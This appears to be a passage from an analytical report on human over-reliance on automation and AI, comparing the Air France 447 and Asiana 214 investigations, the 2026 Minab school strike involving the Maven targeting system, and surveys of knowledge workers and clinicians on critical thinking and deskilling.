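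The NTSB also found a lack of skill. Its *Operational Factors* slides say the pilot was "experienced but lacked critical flying skills". Outside the simulator, he had never before flown a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope. Asiana encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to provide more manual flying, both in training and on normal flights. The investigators thought more practice would most likely have led the pilot to notice the falling speed and add power. That is plausible, but nobody had measured his manual flying before and after he got used to the automation.

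| Kind of cause | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation design | No clear message about the speed readings; a stall warning that stopped during the stall | A complex autothrottle that the manuals explained poorly |
| Skill and training | No practice in manual flying at high altitude | Too little practice in visual approaches and manual flying |
| Trust | Probable doubt about the stall warning; probable reliance on the flight director | Reliance on the autothrottle to maintain speed |
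| Other causes | Ice, surprise, poor coordination, weak follow-up of earlier incidents | A badly managed descent, fatigue, poor communication, weak supervision |

### Comparing accidents with uneventful flights

Neither report can show how dangerous reliance on automation usually is. An NTSB investigator told the Flight Safety Foundation that automation reliance, high workload and confusion about roles had appeared in other accidents, but these factors may be just as common on flights that land safely.

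Accident reports alone can't show whether heavy reliance on automation is associated with extra risk, because they don't record how often crews rely on it in safe landings. For example, investigators might find heavy reliance in 6 of 10 landing accidents. If crews also rely heavily on automation in 60% of safe landings, heavy reliance isn't associated with any extra risk. If they do so in only 20% of safe landings, the odds of an accident are (6/4) ÷ (20/80) = 6 times as high with heavy reliance. A grid company could collect the missing figure by recording how thoroughly operators check plans on ordinary evenings as well as before failures.

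The BEA made a partial comparison of this kind by studying other crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning had found it surprising and irrelevant. Yet none of the known earlier events had led to a major deviation from the flight path. This flight differed in that the pilot kept raising the nose. Failing to carry out the manoeuvre and disbelieving the warning therefore can't explain the crash by themselves.

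The Asiana crew switched off each of the two flight directors, but never had both off at the same time. If they had, the autothrottle would have gone back to maintaining 137 knots, which might have prevented the accident. The pilots would have monitored the speed just as poorly, but there might have been no investigation.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If it did, this case is closer to AI decision support than either air accident is.

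Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that they blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline of that newsletter article overstates their account by naming only AI. In November, Newsweek added ignored warnings to the list of causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive told reporters in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

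The Pentagon has not publicly settled the matter. It began investigating in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

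David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't rule out over-reliance. Suppose an analyst approved the site after seeing Maven's recommendation. At least three explanations would fit:

- The analyst had only the outdated information and would have chosen the same target without AI. The main fault would then lie in the data.
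- The analyst had newer images or a warning but followed the recommendation anyway. This would be over-reliance, and probably automation bias.
- The analyst doubted the recommendation but had no time or colleagues to check it. This would also be over-reliance, but too much trust would not be the reason.

To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, what contrary information the analyst could see, how long the analyst spent checking, and what analysts conclude from the same data without a recommendation. A record of approved targets wouldn't contain this information. The officials and the company also have reasons to prefer different explanations. So far, over-reliance in Minab is an allegation by unnamed officials that the public evidence can neither confirm nor refute.

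### Confidence and critical thinking among 319 knowledge workers

Unlike accident reports, surveys can cover ordinary working days. The best-known survey on AI and thinking at work is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, published in 2025 by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They asked 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, to describe tasks they had done with generative AI, and collected 936 examples. They measured critical thinking by asking the workers whether they had engaged in it. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarises how the answers varied with confidence.

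| What workers were confident in | Reported critical thinking |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | Less |
| Their own ability to do the task without AI | More |
| Their own ability to evaluate the AI's output | More |

General trust in generative AI did not significantly predict critical thinking, which suggests that researchers should ask operators how confident they are in AI for the specific task. An operator may be wary of AI in general but fully confident that it can handle a particular overload, and so check its plan less. The general trust questionnaire that TenneT's operators answered might not detect this.

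In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), the workers also reported less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". Bainbridge described much the same change in industrial plants four decades earlier.

The link between confidence in AI and less thinking does not establish that confidence is the cause. Workers may have been most confident in the AI on tasks that it did well, where less checking was sensible. Checking less could also raise confidence, because people who seldom check an AI's output find few errors and so have little reason to doubt it. Workers who see themselves as capable may report both high confidence and careful thinking, whatever they actually did.

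The survey did not test whether workers who reported critical thinking caught more errors. A grid company could test this by asking operators how confident they are in their own planning, in the AI's planning and in their ability to judge the AI's plans. It could then give them plans with planted errors. Operators who are confident in their judgement but miss the errors would worry the company most, because they would see no need for help.

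### Doctors and nurses who worry about deskilling

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77% of US doctors and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills because of AI. Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in the US between 11 and 14 March, recruiting them through online panels. Even if the panels were representative, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for doctors and 7 for nurses, so the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

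Respondents were asked, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", not whether they had noticed or feared a decline in their own skills. Of the patients surveyed, 68% were concerned, although they have no clinical skills to lose. Many of the doctors may likewise have been thinking about their profession or their younger colleagues. ThePrint's *77% of doctors scared of losing their skills due to AI* (2026) presented this general concern as a personal fear. The published percentages also don't separate mild concern from strong concern.

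The sponsor, Wolters Kluwer, has a commercial interest in the results. It sells UpToDate, a medical reference database that its report names as a trusted place to check AI answers. The report also emphasises that clinicians prefer AI tools built by a trusted medical source to those from a general technology company. This interest may have influenced which questions were included in the survey and which results the report highlighted, though it doesn't make the percentages wrong.

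Clinicians' use of AI grew despite their concerns. The share of doctors who used it at work at least weekly rose from 38% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, and the share of nurses rose from 46% to 70%. The company's chief medical officer told Healthcare Dive that AI was meeting an unmet need. In the survey, 61% of clinicians said AI was making it possible to spend more time on patient care, and 74% of doctors and 64% of nurses believed it could reduce burnout. Since 74% of clinicians were concerned about deskilling, at least 35% must have had that concern and also said AI was freeing time for patient care (74 + 61 − 100). These views are compatible, because a clinician can want AI to take over paperwork but not diagnosis.

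In the survey, 73% of clinicians were also somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Doctors who were misled by wrong advice in experiments might have been just as confident beforehand. In the survey, 77% said that they verify AI output, but a survey can't show how often they do so on a busy ward or how many errors they find.

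### What people say when they can choose the subject

A survey question about deskilling suggests the worry to respondents, whereas an interviewer can start by asking about their work and see whether they raise it themselves. *Controlling Context* (2025), an interview study about AI in chip design, started by asking participants to describe their role, the software they used and which AI tools were most important to them. Open conversation can also reveal things a rating scale misses, such as the university tutors' boredom with checking an AI assistant.

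An interviewer could ask a control room operator what made them suspicious of the last plan they rejected, whether they simulated it, and whether anyone told them if they had been right. The answers could show why an operator who trusts the tool still dislikes using it, or why a colleague enjoys the work more now that the tool handles the tedious part, but not how common either experience is. Operators who volunteer may have stronger opinions than those who don't, and people may say less if they think their manager will recognise them.

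Operators' accounts are most useful if someone collects them before anything goes wrong. The pilot of Asiana 214 told investigators he had felt stressed about landing without a glideslope. If the airline had asked its pilots beforehand which approaches made them uneasy, it could have had him practise this one in the simulator. It would still have needed to test the pilots who said nothing worried them, because some might have had the same skill gap.
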